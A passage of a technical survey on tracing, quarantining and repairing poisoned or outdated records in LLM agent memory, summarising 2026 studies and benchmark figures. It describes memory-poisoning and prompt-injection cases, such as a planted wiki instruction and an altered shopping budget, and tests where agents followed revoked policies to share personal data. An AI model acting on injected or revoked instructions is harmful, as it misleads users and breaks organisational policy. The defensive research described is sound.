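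The label is safe even if the estimate in the second step is wrong. If the software wrongly decides the wiki page didn't matter, the new answer may be worse, but the page can't have influenced the answer's text because the model never saw the page. Most other methods estimate which links to leave out of a provenance graph, whereas this one removes the dependence itself. If the wiki page later proves to be poisoned, the new answer is not among the page's descendants.

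Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with two sizes of Llama 2, an old model. In one test, each question came with 14 separately labeled documents, which allows 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations. The method found exactly the right combinations for 86 percent of questions. Asking the model which documents it had used gave the right result for 2 percent of questions with the smaller model and 13 percent with the larger one.

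On pairs of reliable and unreliable news articles, the method with the smaller model improved 57 percent of the labels that could be improved, and with the larger model 39 percent. In conversations with an agent that searched the web, email or a calendar, it improved 17 and 19 of 20 labels. The first two tests used the correct answer in the second step instead of the model's own, so they exclude errors caused by a poor first answer.

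An attacker can still make the method useless by adding distracting text to an untrusted document. If the first answer then depends on that text, the software can't reproduce that answer from trusted documents, so it keeps the label "untrusted". The method also doesn't help against a false claim in a trusted document, such as the extractor's invented 25.

### Tracing meaning after the run

Another option is to grade links by how much information passed through them. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) uses five levels for how much of its input a model call preserves, from nothing to an exact copy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes labels that show how much an output reveals about each input. It also suggests removing or altering inputs to measure their effect, and studying the model's internal workings.

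Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, combine several kinds of evidence. Their system, NeuroTaint, examines the log of a finished run and looks for paths from untrusted sources to sensitive actions such as sending an email. It keeps its graph between sessions, so it can connect an action with a web page that the agent read days earlier. When it finds a possible path, it checks whether anything really traveled along it:

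1. It looks in the action for a unique marker that it had attached to the source text.
2. It looks for copied fragments.
3. It compares the meaning of the source and the action, using numerical representations of both texts.
4. It repeats the comparison with small pieces of the source, in case one bad sentence is hidden in a long page.
5. If nothing matches, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action with the source replaced by a neutral placeholder.

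The last check is for influence that leaves no trace in the text. For example, a wiki page might tell the searcher to send its results to another address. The message it sends might contain only genuine results, but the searcher would not have sent it without reading the page.

Cai and colleagues compared NeuroTaint with FIDES on 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted content was meant to affect a sensitive action in half of the scenarios.

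| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Flows found, of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 |

FIDES did badly partly because whenever it reported a path from a source to an action, the test counted that path as a flow. A path exists whenever an agent searches the web and then writes a report, even if nothing from the search enters the report. FIDES was built to block such paths before anyone can inspect the result, so its design tolerates false alarms.

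The comparison also has problems unrelated to granularity. FIDES was right in 202 of 400 cases, about as often as a coin toss, and flagging every scenario would have given a higher F1 (0.667). It raised no alarms in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses, probably because the test setup failed to connect FIDES to those frameworks properly.

Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved repeated rewording or other cases where the source's meaning was hard to recognize in the action. Most of its false alarms came from texts on the same topic or from facts the model could have known already. Both are likely in the bus pipeline. The analyst's figure of 65 might match a trusted inventory and an untrusted page equally well, so similarity can't show which one it came from.

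NeuroTaint found 93.5 percent of the flows in the main test, where the agents used GPT-4.1 mini, but 54.7 percent when they used Claude Opus 4.6. Cai and colleagues suggest that the stronger model resisted some attacks before any content reached the action. The benchmark still counts those scenarios as flows because its labels describe what should happen rather than what did, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that NeuroTaint became worse at tracing.

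A more basic weakness of the placeholder check is that it removes only one source at a time. If two poisoned pages contain the same instruction, the agent would still follow it after either one is removed, so the check could clear both.

### How many descendants are wrong

Even a perfect record of influence can mark far more work than needs repair. Chae, Luo and colleagues measured this excess in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (November 2026), using a setting where they knew every dependence. In each of 50 simulated episodes, an assistant received 24 invented facts about companies, ports and warehouses, 6 of which were wrong. It answered yes-or-no questions by fixed rules, such as "at least two of these four facts are true". It saved its conclusions and used them to reach later ones, in chains of up to five levels. The software replaced each wrong fact 20 steps after it arrived.

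Correcting a fact does not correct the conclusions already drawn from it. Chae and colleagues found that later answers were right 90.7 percent of the time when they left such a conclusion in memory and 99.6 percent of the time when they removed it.

They distinguish three groups of conclusions for each correction:

- **Structural descendants** depended on the corrected fact when the assistant formed them.
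- **Update-sensitive descendants** are those whose correct answer changes because of the correction.
- **Stale descendants** have a stored answer that disagrees with the corrected facts.

The last two groups can differ because the assistant sometimes makes mistakes. For example, it might store "no" when the answer should have been "yes" from the start. The correction then doesn't change the right answer, but the stored answer still needs repair.

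With DeepSeek Flash as the assistant, the corrections had 2,630 structural descendants, counting a conclusion once for each correction it descended from. Of these, 682 (26 percent) were stale. The proportion was almost the same with GPT-5.6 Luna. A repair that withdrew every structural descendant would therefore redo about three sound conclusions for each bad one.

### Half the lineage, nearly all the errors

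Chae and colleagues next asked a language model to record which items in memory materially supported each new conclusion. The links it recorded led from a corrected fact to 68 percent of the structural descendants at the first level, but to only 50 or 51 percent at the fifth, depending on the assistant. Across all five levels, they still led to 95 to 100 percent of the stale conclusions.

They compared these links with four other graphs built on the same conclusions:

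- The full graph has every dependence that the rules require.
- The agreement graph keeps only inputs that point the same way as the conclusion. For a "yes", these are the facts that count toward "yes".
- The but-for graph keeps an input only if changing it alone would change the conclusion.
- The random graph has as many correct and incorrect links into each conclusion as the model's graph, but chooses them at random.

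The repair procedure always withdrew and then re-derived everything that could be reached from the corrected fact. The ranges in the table cover the two assistants, with all levels combined.

| Graph | True links included | Stale conclusions reached | Conclusions redone per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 100% | 8.2 |
| Model's links | 69% | 98–100% | 5.9–6.0 |
| Agreement | 68% | 97–100% | 5.7–5.8 |
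| But-for | 42–43% | 83–85% | 3.3 |
| Random | 69% | 66–68% | 6.2–6.3 |

The random graph has the same size and accuracy as the model's graph but misses about a third of the stale conclusions. A count of correct links therefore can't show whether a graph is good enough for repair. When GPT-5.6 Luna replaced DeepSeek Flash, it recorded more of the true links (78 percent), but this added almost one conclusion per episode to the repair work without reaching more stale ones.

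Chae and colleagues also deliberately damaged the full graph. Removing a tenth of its links lowered the share of stale conclusions reached through the graph to 85 percent, and removing half lowered it to 37 percent, so errors could remain in memory. Adding false links until they made up a third of the graph never hid a stale conclusion, but it wasted some work by raising the number of conclusions redone from 10.0 to 18.1 per episode.

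### Certificates and the two-of-four rule

The model's graph does well because it nearly always contains a certificate, a set of inputs that forces the conclusion whatever the other inputs are. In a provenance polynomial, a certificate would correspond to a single product of sources.

Suppose the city calls its fleet "partly electric" if at least two of its four depots have electric buses. According to the inventories, the northern, southern and eastern depots have some and the western depot has none, so the answer is "yes".

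A but-for test records a link between an inventory and the answer only if changing that inventory alone would change the answer. If the northern depot had no electric buses, the southern and eastern depots would still make two, so the answer would still be "yes". It would also stay "yes" if instead the southern or the eastern depot had none, or if the western depot had some. The test therefore records no links.

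Now the northern inventory turns out to be wrong, and that depot has no electric buses. The answer is still "yes", and since there are no links, nothing happens. Later someone corrects the southern inventory in the same way. Only the eastern depot is left, so the answer should be "no". The first correction had made the southern inventory decisive, but nobody ran the test again, so no link leads from that inventory to the stored "yes".

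A certificate avoids this. The northern and southern inventories together force a "yes", so the system records those two links.

| Event | What the system does | Stored answer | New certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusion is new | Records two links | Yes | North, south |
| Correction of the northern inventory | Follows the link and checks all four depots | Yes | South, east |
| Correction of the southern inventory | Follows the link and checks all four depots | No | North, south, west |

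If someone had corrected the eastern inventory first, the system would correctly have done nothing, because the northern and southern depots still guaranteed the "yes".

In the experiment, no single input was decisive for 21 percent of conclusions. Of the 737 conclusions that became stale, 104 (14.1 percent) needed two or more corrections before their answer changed.

### What the two propositions guarantee

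Chae and colleagues proved two results about when a partial graph is enough. Proposition 1 concerns the agreement graph and a single correction. It makes three assumptions:

- Each input to a rule can push the answer in only one direction. "At least two of four" qualifies. "Exactly two of four" does not, because a third true input turns a "yes" back into a "no".
- Only one source fact changes.
- Every stored conclusion was correct just before the change.

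If all three hold, the agreement links, based on the values just before the correction, lead from the corrected fact to every conclusion whose correct answer changes. This is because a "yes" can become a "no" only if at least one input that supported it has changed, and the agreement graph has a link for that input. If the input was itself a conclusion, the same argument applies one level further back.

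Proposition 2 covers any number of corrections, one after another or several at once, and permits other kinds of rule. It assumes that the dependences and the rules stay fixed, that each input has a limited set of possible values, and that three further conditions hold:

1. The assistant computes each conclusion correctly from the inputs stored at the time.
2. The recorded links into each conclusion contain a certificate.
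3. After each correction, the system withdraws everything it can reach from the changed facts. It then derives those conclusions again in order, using the current values of all their inputs, and records new certificates.

Every stored conclusion then agrees with the current source facts after each correction. If the system doesn't revisit a conclusion, nothing in its certificate has changed, so the conclusion still holds. When it revisits one, it derives that conclusion again from inputs that are already up to date. A conclusion is guaranteed to be true only after someone has corrected every wrong fact behind it.

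The third condition limits what a system can leave out. In the example, the certificate named two depots, but the check after each correction needed all four. The certificate saves repair work, but the system still needs the full list of inputs. In the experiment, the rule supplied that list. An analyst that writes a paragraph from twelve files follows no such rule, so the runtime would have to save the list separately. When Chae and colleagues withheld a quarter of the required inputs from the assistant, the model's links reached only 80 percent of the stale conclusions, and even the full graph left many wrong answers.

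The model's links don't strictly satisfy the second condition either. They lacked a certificate for 5 of 4,166 correctly computed conclusions, though none of these omissions left a stale conclusion unrepaired. Repair missed 16 stale conclusions in that test, all of which traced back to mistakes by GPT-5.6 Luna as the assistant. Those mistakes violate the first condition, as does the extractor's invented 25, since no input leads to it. Chae and colleagues supplied every correction at a set time, so their method begins only after someone has found the error.

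With rules such as "exactly two of four", the agreement graph reached 41 to 42 percent of stale conclusions. The smallest certificates and the model's links still reached 99 to 100 percent, but they had to include more inputs, so they saved less work.

### When every link is essential

The saving depends on how redundant the inputs are. If a "yes" requires at least two of four facts to be true, its certificate contains two facts. If one true fact is enough, the certificate contains one. A sum needs all of its inputs, because changing any of them changes the result. If the analyst gets the total of 65 buses by adding the two inventories, the record must include both.

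Lookup chains have no redundancy either. To find out who is responsible for route 7, an agent might look up which depot operates the route and then who manages that depot. If the route moves to another depot or the depot gets a new manager, the answer normally changes. Each step has a single input, so no input can be left out.

Chae and colleagues tested this with chains of facts from the public benchmark MemoryAgentBench. After an earlier fact changed, 94 to 100 percent of the intermediate answers that depended on it became wrong, compared with about a quarter in the main experiment. The model's links reached 75 to 98 percent of the structural descendants and almost exactly the same share of the stale ones. Final answers were about as accurate as with perfect links, even where repair had missed a quarter of the stale intermediate answers. Accuracy on the final questions therefore may not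 reveal errors that remain in memory.

These chains also fall outside Proposition 2, which assumes fixed dependences. If a correction moves route 7 to the northern depot, the agent has to look up a different manager, so the answer depends on different facts.

For text, certificates are more useful when the system stores each claim separately. Chae and colleagues point out that each claim in a summary needs its own certificate. If the system stores the summary as one item, it must combine the certificates of all the claims into one record. When the southern inventory is corrected, the system would then withdraw the writer's whole report, including the sentence about the 13 bus routes. Storing each claim separately lets it withdraw only the claims whose certificates include that inventory. Chae and colleagues tested yes-or-no conclusions and single lookup answers, and they leave free-form summaries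 and memories shared by several agents to future work.

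## Does quarantine keep bad records and their descendants out of use?

Even after a system traces which claims depend on a bad inventory, the writer can still read them again. Quarantine aims to prevent this by keeping a suspect item for audit while barring agents from using it. The memory system has to mark the item as invalid, and every search has to exclude marked items, because marking an item doesn't by itself keep it out of search results.

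Zep, the company that develops the Graphiti memory system, explains in a blog post that it marks contradicted facts as expired rather than deleting them, so that a search can return a coherent history. For example, after Maria is promoted from junior to senior manager, the store still records that she was a junior manager. That history helps an auditor, but it can mislead an agent that needs to know what is true now.

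### A revoked policy in five memory systems

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep (which uses the same engine), mem0, LangMem and cognee. In eight of their nine scenarios, an old policy permits something harmful, such as sending personal data to outside vendors, and a new policy forbids it. In the ninth, the old record is an instruction to grant access.

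Shen and colleagues stored both versions, searched the memory with an ordinary question and gave the results to an agent, which chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The agent received only the text of each record, without its date or status. They ran ten trials for each pairing of nine models and nine scenarios, or 810 trials per configuration.

The researchers added the policies to the memory in one of two ways. With direct entry, they wrote both records in the system's own format, including a revocation mark if the format had one. With plain text, they supplied prose explaining that one policy had replaced the other, and the system had to detect and record the change itself.

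| System | After direct entry | After plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti, default settings | Search returns the revoked record | Marks the old policy in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| mem0, default settings | Search hides the revoked record | Never marks it and keeps both versions |
| mem0, filter switched off | Search returns the revoked record | Never marks it and keeps both versions |
| LangMem and cognee, default settings | The old record is gone | Never mark it and keep both versions |
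| Zep Community Edition, default settings | Not possible | Marks it in 6 of 9 scenarios but hides the mark from applications |

The systems failed in three ways:

- **The system never records the revocation.** From plain text, mem0, LangMem and cognee stored both policies as if both were in force.
- **The system records the revocation but hides it.** Zep returned revoked facts without their status, so an application had no way to filter them out.
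- **The mark is visible, but the search ignores it.** Graphiti returned the revoked record with its status and left the filtering to the application. mem0 did the same once the researchers had switched off its filter.

With its default settings, mem0 hid a record that carried a mark, and no agent took the unsafe action in any of those 810 trials. The claim in the paper's abstract that no system enforces revocation by default therefore holds for plain text, but not for marked records in mem0.

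mem0's filter has gaps of its own. As Mem0's *memory expiration* page explains, an application can still fetch an expired memory by its ID. Expiry dates have no time of day, so a memory that expires today stays visible until midnight UTC, and a date that the software can't read doesn't hide the memory at all. For Zep's current hosted product, which is not the version in the test, Zep's *Searching the Graph* lists date filters as an option that applications must set themselves.

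### How often agents followed the revoked policy

Graphiti and unfiltered mem0 returned both versions after direct entry and ranked the revoked one first in every scenario. Agents then took the unsafe action in 358 of 810 trials with Graphiti (44.2 percent) and 341 of 810 with mem0 (42.1 percent).

Shen and colleagues attribute the ranking to the wording. Old policies tended to use more absolute language, which the search scored as closer to the question. But the researchers wrote the policies, so an organization's real policies might rank differently.

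The overall rate also depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. Agents took the unsafe action in 81.0 percent of trials when their instructions contained no rule against it, and in 12.9 percent when the instructions did contain one. Most of the unsafe actions in that second group came from a single scenario about deleting backups. The two groups of scenarios differ in other respects too, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the rule alone.

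Rates for individual models ranged from 15.0 percent for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5.5 at 33.3 percent. More capable models were not reliably safer, which is unsurprising because the search results did not show which policy was current.

How the records entered the memory also mattered. When Graphiti processed plain text itself, agents took the unsafe action in 81 of 810 trials (10.0 percent). With Zep, which uses the same engine, they took it in 364 of 810 (44.9 percent).

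A simple filter that excluded records with a visible mark from the search reduced unsafe actions from 699 to 0 in 1,620 trials. Telling the agent to disregard superseded facts lowered the rate of unsafe actions only to 37.2 percent. Checking the agent's chosen action against current policy lowered it to 18.1 percent, even though the checker had the text of the revoked policy.

The filter has to cover every agent that reads the store. In another test, one agent acted, a second reviewed the decision by searching the same Graphiti memory with its own question, and a third planned the next request. When the first agent chose the unsafe action, the reviewer chose it too in 341 of 354 runs (96.3 percent). With the filter on all three agents' searches, none of them chose the unsafe action.

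### Checking validity when an agent reads

An origin check can't detect these records, just as it can't detect the northern depot's outdated inventory. The organization itself wrote the old policy, and revoking the policy changes neither its signature nor its trust label.

Shen and colleagues therefore built a guard that sits between the agent and the memory and checks each set of search results:

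1. It withholds every record that the memory system has visibly marked as revoked.
2. It compares the remaining records in pairs. Two records conflict if they seem to be about the same subject and also disagree.
3. It withholds the older record of a conflicting pair. If it can't tell which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

For the second step, let *W*(*x*) be the set of meaningful words in record *x*. Two records count as being about the same subject if

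|*W*(*x*) ∩ *W*(*y*)| / min(|*W*(*x*)|, |*W*(*y*)|) ≥ 0.45.

Two records count as conflicting if they contain opposite terms, if both contain numbers but none in common, or if one has more negations than the other. The guard stops withholding records for conflicts once it has removed 60 percent of the results, because that many conflicts would suggest a fault in the test. It gives the application a separate list of the withheld records and the reasons for withholding them.

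The caution about dates came from a failure in an earlier version, which inferred age from the order of the search results. With a memory system that exposed no dates, that version withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, raising the unsafe rate from 0 to 100 percent.

When the memory system exposes its marks, the guard and the simple filter perform equally well because both read the same marks. The guard's comparison of texts matters only after plain-text entry, where the results were mixed. Compared with the simple filter, the guard reduced unsafe actions from 364 to 315 with Zep and from 5 and 24 to zero in the two mem0 configurations. Unsafe actions rose from 81 to 83 with Graphiti and from 44 to 53 with cognee.

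With Zep, the guard caught only 4 of 14 revoked facts, because Zep splits a policy into several facts and revokes only some of them. Across all configurations with plain text, the guard also withheld 22 of 132 current facts. In the bus pipeline, for example, "The northern depot has 40 electric buses" and "The southern depot has 25 electric buses" are both true. The guard would still withhold the older one, because the two share the words "depot", "electric" and "buses", score well above 0.45, and have no number in common.

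### Descendants without a mark

A filter on revoked records doesn't block what agents have already written from them. In another experiment with Graphiti, Shen and colleagues took runs in which an agent had followed the revoked policy and saved its decision as an ordinary record, then gave related tasks to new agents. Even with the filter on, the new agents chose the unsafe action in 72 to 83 percent of runs, because the saved decision wasn't marked as revoked.

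When the researchers instead passed the decisions through Graphiti's usual processing, it stored only 43 of 358 and marked 21 of those as superseded. The unsafe rate with the filter was then 7.5 to 12.8 percent. An application that logs every decision would be closer to the higher figures.

Deletion has the same weakness. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that tools for forgetting typically edit or remove one version of a record but leave summaries and other copies derived from it in place.

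A descendant can also be wrong without repeating any of the source's text. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, describe an agent that knows a user is free on Friday afternoon and concludes that a 3 p.m. review is feasible. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. If the memory update changes only the user's availability, the conclusion remains and the agent schedules the review.

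StateGraph tries to recover the links between premises and conclusions from the interaction history. For each possible link, it asks a language model whether the conclusion would still hold without the premise. It withdraws the conclusion only if the answer is no and no independent support remains, and it flags weaker cases as uncertain. On 50 hand-written cases, its F1 score for identifying affected items was higher than that of a reimplemented rival system, by 6.9 points for direct consequences and 26.0 points for consequences three or more steps away. The test is small, but it suggests that explicit links matter most on long chains.

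### Withdrawing everything first

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai et al., 2026) measured how many descendants existing memory systems leave in use. The researchers took records of agents' work from two benchmarks, ToolBench and MemoryArena, and simulated deleting a source, correcting a source, and changing a tool's interface. Afterwards, six memory systems, including mem0 and Graphiti, left 69.8 to 94.3 percent of the affected items available, and at least 92 percent of later actions used invalid information. None of the six has a function for withdrawing descendants, so the test shows what happens without one.

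MemoRepair, the system Zhao and colleagues propose, has that function:

1. **Withdraw.** It follows the provenance graph from the bad source and blocks access to the source and all its descendants before any repair begins.
2. **Plan replacements.** For each descendant, it looks for a way to build a new version from sources that are still valid. It might use selective replay or have a model write the item again. If there is no way, the item stays withdrawn.
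3. **Select.** It chooses which replacements are worth their cost. If one replacement needs another, it must choose both.
4. **Build and publish.** It builds the selected items in order, tests each one, and makes available only those that pass. If an item fails, everything that needs it stays withdrawn too.

The first step deliberately withdraws too much, since Chae and colleagues found that many descendants of a corrected fact are still right. But an item isn't suspect merely because it came after the fault. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), which describes a related repair method, likewise counts an item as affected only if it explicitly depends on the fault.

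The order of the steps matters because repair takes time. When Zhao and colleagues removed the barrier, repair took about half as long, but every affected item stayed available in the meantime. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers similar protection for agents that share a memory. One of its reading levels hides any record with an ancestor whose invalidation is pending. Once a source is revoked, MemTX permanently revokes the beliefs derived from it but quarantines summaries until someone rebuilds them. It can't recall an email that an agent has already sent, so it logs the email as an escaped effect.

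### Choosing which items to repair

For the selection step, each item *i* has a value *w*ᵢ and a repair cost *c*ᵢ. MemoRepair looks for the set of items with the highest total of

*w*ᵢ − λ*c*ᵢ,

where λ sets how heavily cost counts. A set is allowed only if it contains every prerequisite of its members.

Suppose the northern inventory turns out to be wrong, and a corrected one is available. The extractor's table depends on the inventory, the total is computed from the table, and an old newsletter draft quotes the total. Let λ be 0.5.

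| Item | Needs | Value | Cost | Value − 0.5 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Nothing else | 1 | 6 | −2 |
| Total | Table | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Newsletter draft | Total | 2 | 8 | −2 |

MemoRepair has four allowed choices. Repairing nothing scores 0, repairing only the table scores −2, repairing the table and the total scores −2 + 4 = 2, and repairing all three items scores −2 + 4 − 2 = 0. MemoRepair would therefore repair the table and the total and leave the newsletter draft withdrawn.

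The table is worth repairing only because the total can't be rebuilt without it. If λ were 1, the table would score −5 and the total 3, so MemoRepair would repair nothing. Larger graphs have too many combinations to list, but Zhao and colleagues prove that the problem is equivalent to finding a minimum cut in a network, which fast algorithms can solve exactly.

MemoRepair published replacements for 22 to 45 percent of the descendants that had a repair plan on ToolBench, and for 5 to 33 percent on MemoryArena, depending on the type of event. Attempting every possible repair would have restored only slightly more, and MemoRepair's selection cut the repair cost by 24 to 43 percent. Most descendants stayed in quarantine whichever method chose the repairs.

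It is less clear how much this affects an agent's work. Zhao and colleagues report a task score, but they calculate it from which items are missing or outdated, not from how well agents completed the tasks.

Rebuilt items need testing before publication because models often rebuild them incorrectly. In *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), four open models had to update values that depended on a user's own definitions, such as a list of "important contacts". None of them got more than 25 percent of the changed values right. The choice of test also matters. In MemoRepair's experiments, the false-pass rate was 88.6 percent when only the format was checked and 29.8 percent when only task performance was checked.

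### When links are missing

Assuming complete provenance, where every item is linked to everything that influenced it, MemoRepair left 0 percent of affected items available. This follows from the design, and any system that withdrew every descendant would achieve the same result, even if it repaired nothing.

Zhao and colleagues tested the assumption by deleting a small share of the links at random. The last column compares their results with a simple model in which a single chain of 19 links connects each affected item to the bad source. If a share *p* of links is missing, the chain has at least one missing link with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁹.

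| Links missing | Affected items still available | Simple model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 31.9% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 62.3% |

The real graphs may not have this shape, but the close match illustrates why small gaps do so much damage. A missing link near the source hides everything beyond it. Missing links had much less effect on the shorter chains in the experiment by Chae and colleagues.

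Agents create such gaps when a system relies on them to declare their sources. In one family of MemTX's tests, an agent copied private content into a shared summary without naming the original record, then acted on the summary. MemTX and all eight systems it was compared with failed every such case with all five models. MemTX could have blocked the copy if the agent had declared its source.

Guessing a record's sources afterwards also leaves gaps. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 35 secrets, such as door codes, in recorded conversations and had a small model write memories from those conversations. Their system, Linera, encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of its parents. Destroying a source's key makes all its descendants unreadable, even in backups. This is stricter than quarantine because auditors can't read them either.

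When Linera recorded only the three items closest in meaning to a memory as its parents, the topics of 3 of the 35 secrets were still readable after deletion. With a larger model and more conversations, the topics of 13 of 71 were still readable. When Linera counted everything in the model's context as a parent, none of the secrets could be traced, but in the smaller test it erased 526 items instead of 56.

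With a complete record, the share of memories lost when messages are withdrawn depends on how much the model reads before it writes. If a memory draws on *f* messages and a random share *p* of all messages is withdrawn, the memory survives with a probability of about (1 − *p*)ᶠ. When Ameur and colleagues had the larger model summarize whole sessions along with earlier summaries, each memory drew on about 180 messages, and withdrawing 1 percent of messages erased 73.0 percent of memories. When the model wrote from four messages at a time, the same withdrawal erased 3.8 percent. Answers to questions about the conversations were also better with the memories written from short passages, even before anything was deleted.

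## Can the affected work be rolled back and rebuilt?

Quarantine keeps a bad record away from later agents, but it doesn't correct the answers and decisions that agents have already based on it. Correcting those requires a rollback, which withdraws whatever depended on the bad input and restores or rebuilds a sound state. One way to rebuild is selective replay, which repeats only the steps the bad input affected.

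### One poisoned preference, step by step

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method called dependency-guided rollback repair. Suppose a user tells a shopping assistant to spend at most $80 on running shoes, and the assistant saves this preference. An attacker then changes the saved figure to $180. When the user later asks for a pair, the assistant claims that the budget is $180, plans a search up to that price, calls the search tool and recommends shoes for $165. It also saves a new memory that the user's sportswear budget is $180.

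Once someone has identified the poisoned preference, the repair takes five steps:

1. **Build the graph.** The runtime has stored, with every step and memory, the identifiers of the items it came from. Ordinary code turns these into arrows. The poisoned preference leads to the claim, the claim leads to the plan and the new memory, and the plan leads to the search and the recommendation.
2. **Trace the descendants.** The method follows the arrows from the step that saved the preference. An unrelated lookup of the user's address stays out of the affected set, even if it came later.
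3. **Spare items with independent support.** An affected claim, plan or answer survives if it also cites a sound memory, claim or tool result from outside the affected set. The claim about the budget cites only the preference and the user's request. Requests never count in this check, because they set a step in motion but don't independently verify it.
4. **Invalidate the rest.** The method deletes the poisoned preference. It quarantines the new memory if that has no other support and repeats a detail, such as the $180, that no sound memory contains. The claim, plan, search results and recommendation can no longer serve as evidence.
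5. **Replay what the answer needs.** The agent repeats the step that saved the preference, which should restore the $80 from the user's own words. It then makes a new claim, plan, search and recommendation. If an affected step can't influence the final answer, the method leaves it invalid and doesn't repeat it.

Repeating a tool call can matter more than rewriting the answer. In one test case, a poisoned memory made a shop's price for a product appear to be $88.67 instead of $63.99, so the agent recommended a competitor that charged $66.95. Rollback repair called the price comparison tool again and recovered the $63.99 price. Another method deleted the poisoned memory but still gave the wrong answer, because it didn't recover the correct price from the tool.

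### What the 150-case test found

Wang, Yu and colleagues built 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. The faulty memories were poisoned, stale, taken from another user, or distorted by a bad summary. A case counted as recovered if the new answer contained every expected fact and none of the false ones. To test whether the fault recurred, the researchers loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent and repeated the user's last request.

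The strongest competing method used a language model as a judge to read the failed run and decide what to delete and repeat. All results in the table are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The third column is derived from the first two.

| Method | Cases recovered | Recovered cases in which the fault recurred | Cases recovered without recurrence | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 62.7% | 5.70 |
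| Model as judge | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68.0% | 9.80 |
| Rollback repair, replaying nearly everything | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78.0% | 24.01 |
| Emptying the memory and answering again | 40.7% | 19.7% | 32.7% | 4.03 |

Rollback repair corrected the most answers and used 41.8 percent fewer model calls than the judge, but the judge's repairs lasted in more cases. Replaying nearly everything did better still, though it took about four times the resources of selective replay. The gain from replaying more suggests that selective replay left some harmful effects in memory.

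Stale records caused 25 of the 34 recurrences. Among the other three types of fault, 9 of 96 recovered cases failed again, and none of those nine involved a poisoned memory. The researchers don't establish why stale records are so persistent. One possible reason is that the repair can draw on the earlier conversation, while the fresh agent has only the saved memories. The repaired answer could then be right even though the current value was never restored to memory.

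The high recurrence rate may also be specific to GPT-4o. After rollback repair, faults recurred in 9.1 percent of recovered cases with Gemini 3.6 Flash and 6.1 percent with Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 10.8 and 19.6 percent for the judge. Rollback repair recovered fewer cases with these models than with GPT-4o (73.3 and 66.0 percent), and the judge recovered slightly more cases than rollback repair with Gemini. Each configuration ran only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

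A second test used 50 cases adapted from LongMemEval-V2, a public memory benchmark. All the faults were poisoned memories, and 45 cases had two to four. Rollback repair recovered 68.0 percent of cases, compared with 54.0 percent for a method adapted from AgentTrace and 26.0 percent for the judge. Faults recurred in 5.9 percent of the cases that rollback repair recovered. In one case, three memories contained the same wrong name for a button on a web page. The judge deleted all three and then produced the wrong name again, while rollback repair rechecked the page and found the right one.

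In both tests, every method received a list of the faulty memories, so the results don't measure how well an agent would find them. The recurrence test also repeats only one request. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, point out that one successful path is enough to demonstrate an attack, but proving recovery requires checking the places where the fault could take effect later. They surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing descendants, or on what happens when an agent keeps learning after a repair.

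### When one supporting source is too few

Rollback repair spares an item if a single sound source supports any part of it. If the assistant's plan sets a wrong budget of $180 and a shoe size, and cites a sound memory for the size, the plan survives with the wrong budget. Wang, Yu and colleagues describe the same problem with a travel plan that sets a destination and a budget. When they removed the support check, recovery rose from 85.3 to 88.0 percent, but the share of sound memories that survived fell from 100 to 98.6 percent, and the repair needed 14 percent more model calls.

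Saved memories pass the check even more easily, because any path back to a user's message is enough. In the main test, 141 of the 143 suspect derived memories passed, and the method quarantined none. The assistant's new memory about the sportswear budget would probably pass too, since the claim behind it cites the user's request. The 150 cases therefore show that the method can delete a known fault and redo the work based on it, but they hardly test whether it can clean up derived memories.

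*Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) tested recorded support more strictly. A model built a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts) from 300 abstracts of cancer research, including 61 from papers since retracted. For each item, the model also wrote a "receipt" listing alternative sets of evidence, each supposedly sufficient on its own. In Green and colleagues' notation, a receipt has the form A·B + C. Choudhary removed the retracted abstracts and asked the model five times whether it would still reach each affected conclusion from the remaining evidence.

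The receipts for summaries were wrong about two thirds of the time, and every error kept a summary the model would no longer have written. Only six summaries gave a clear result in that test, but in ten further tests with randomly chosen abstracts, 41 percent of 109 receipts were wrong. The errors occurred because evidence for one sentence counted as support for the whole summary, which is similar to the problem with the shopping plan. When the model wrote a receipt for each sentence instead, all 61 sentences with a clear result passed. In another test, which withdrew every fact that used an unsound type of relation, 88 percent of the sentence receipts were right.

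The retest can also mislead, because a model may repeat a conclusion it learned in training even if none of the remaining abstracts supports it.

Rebuilding the whole graph would remove everything taken from the retracted papers without relying on receipts, but it would also replace thousands of items that nobody had questioned. Two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted abstracts changed 6,248. Comparing the new graph with the old one therefore wouldn't show which differences were due to the retraction.

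Removing too little is also a problem. Choudhary found that 32.2 percent of searches returned at least one invalid item before any cleanup. Deleting only the facts taken directly from the retracted abstracts lowered this to 28.0 percent, because the derived items remained. Following the receipts lowered it to 0.8 percent, and deleting every affected summary as well lowered it to 0.4 percent.

### Different repairs for beliefs, summaries and actions

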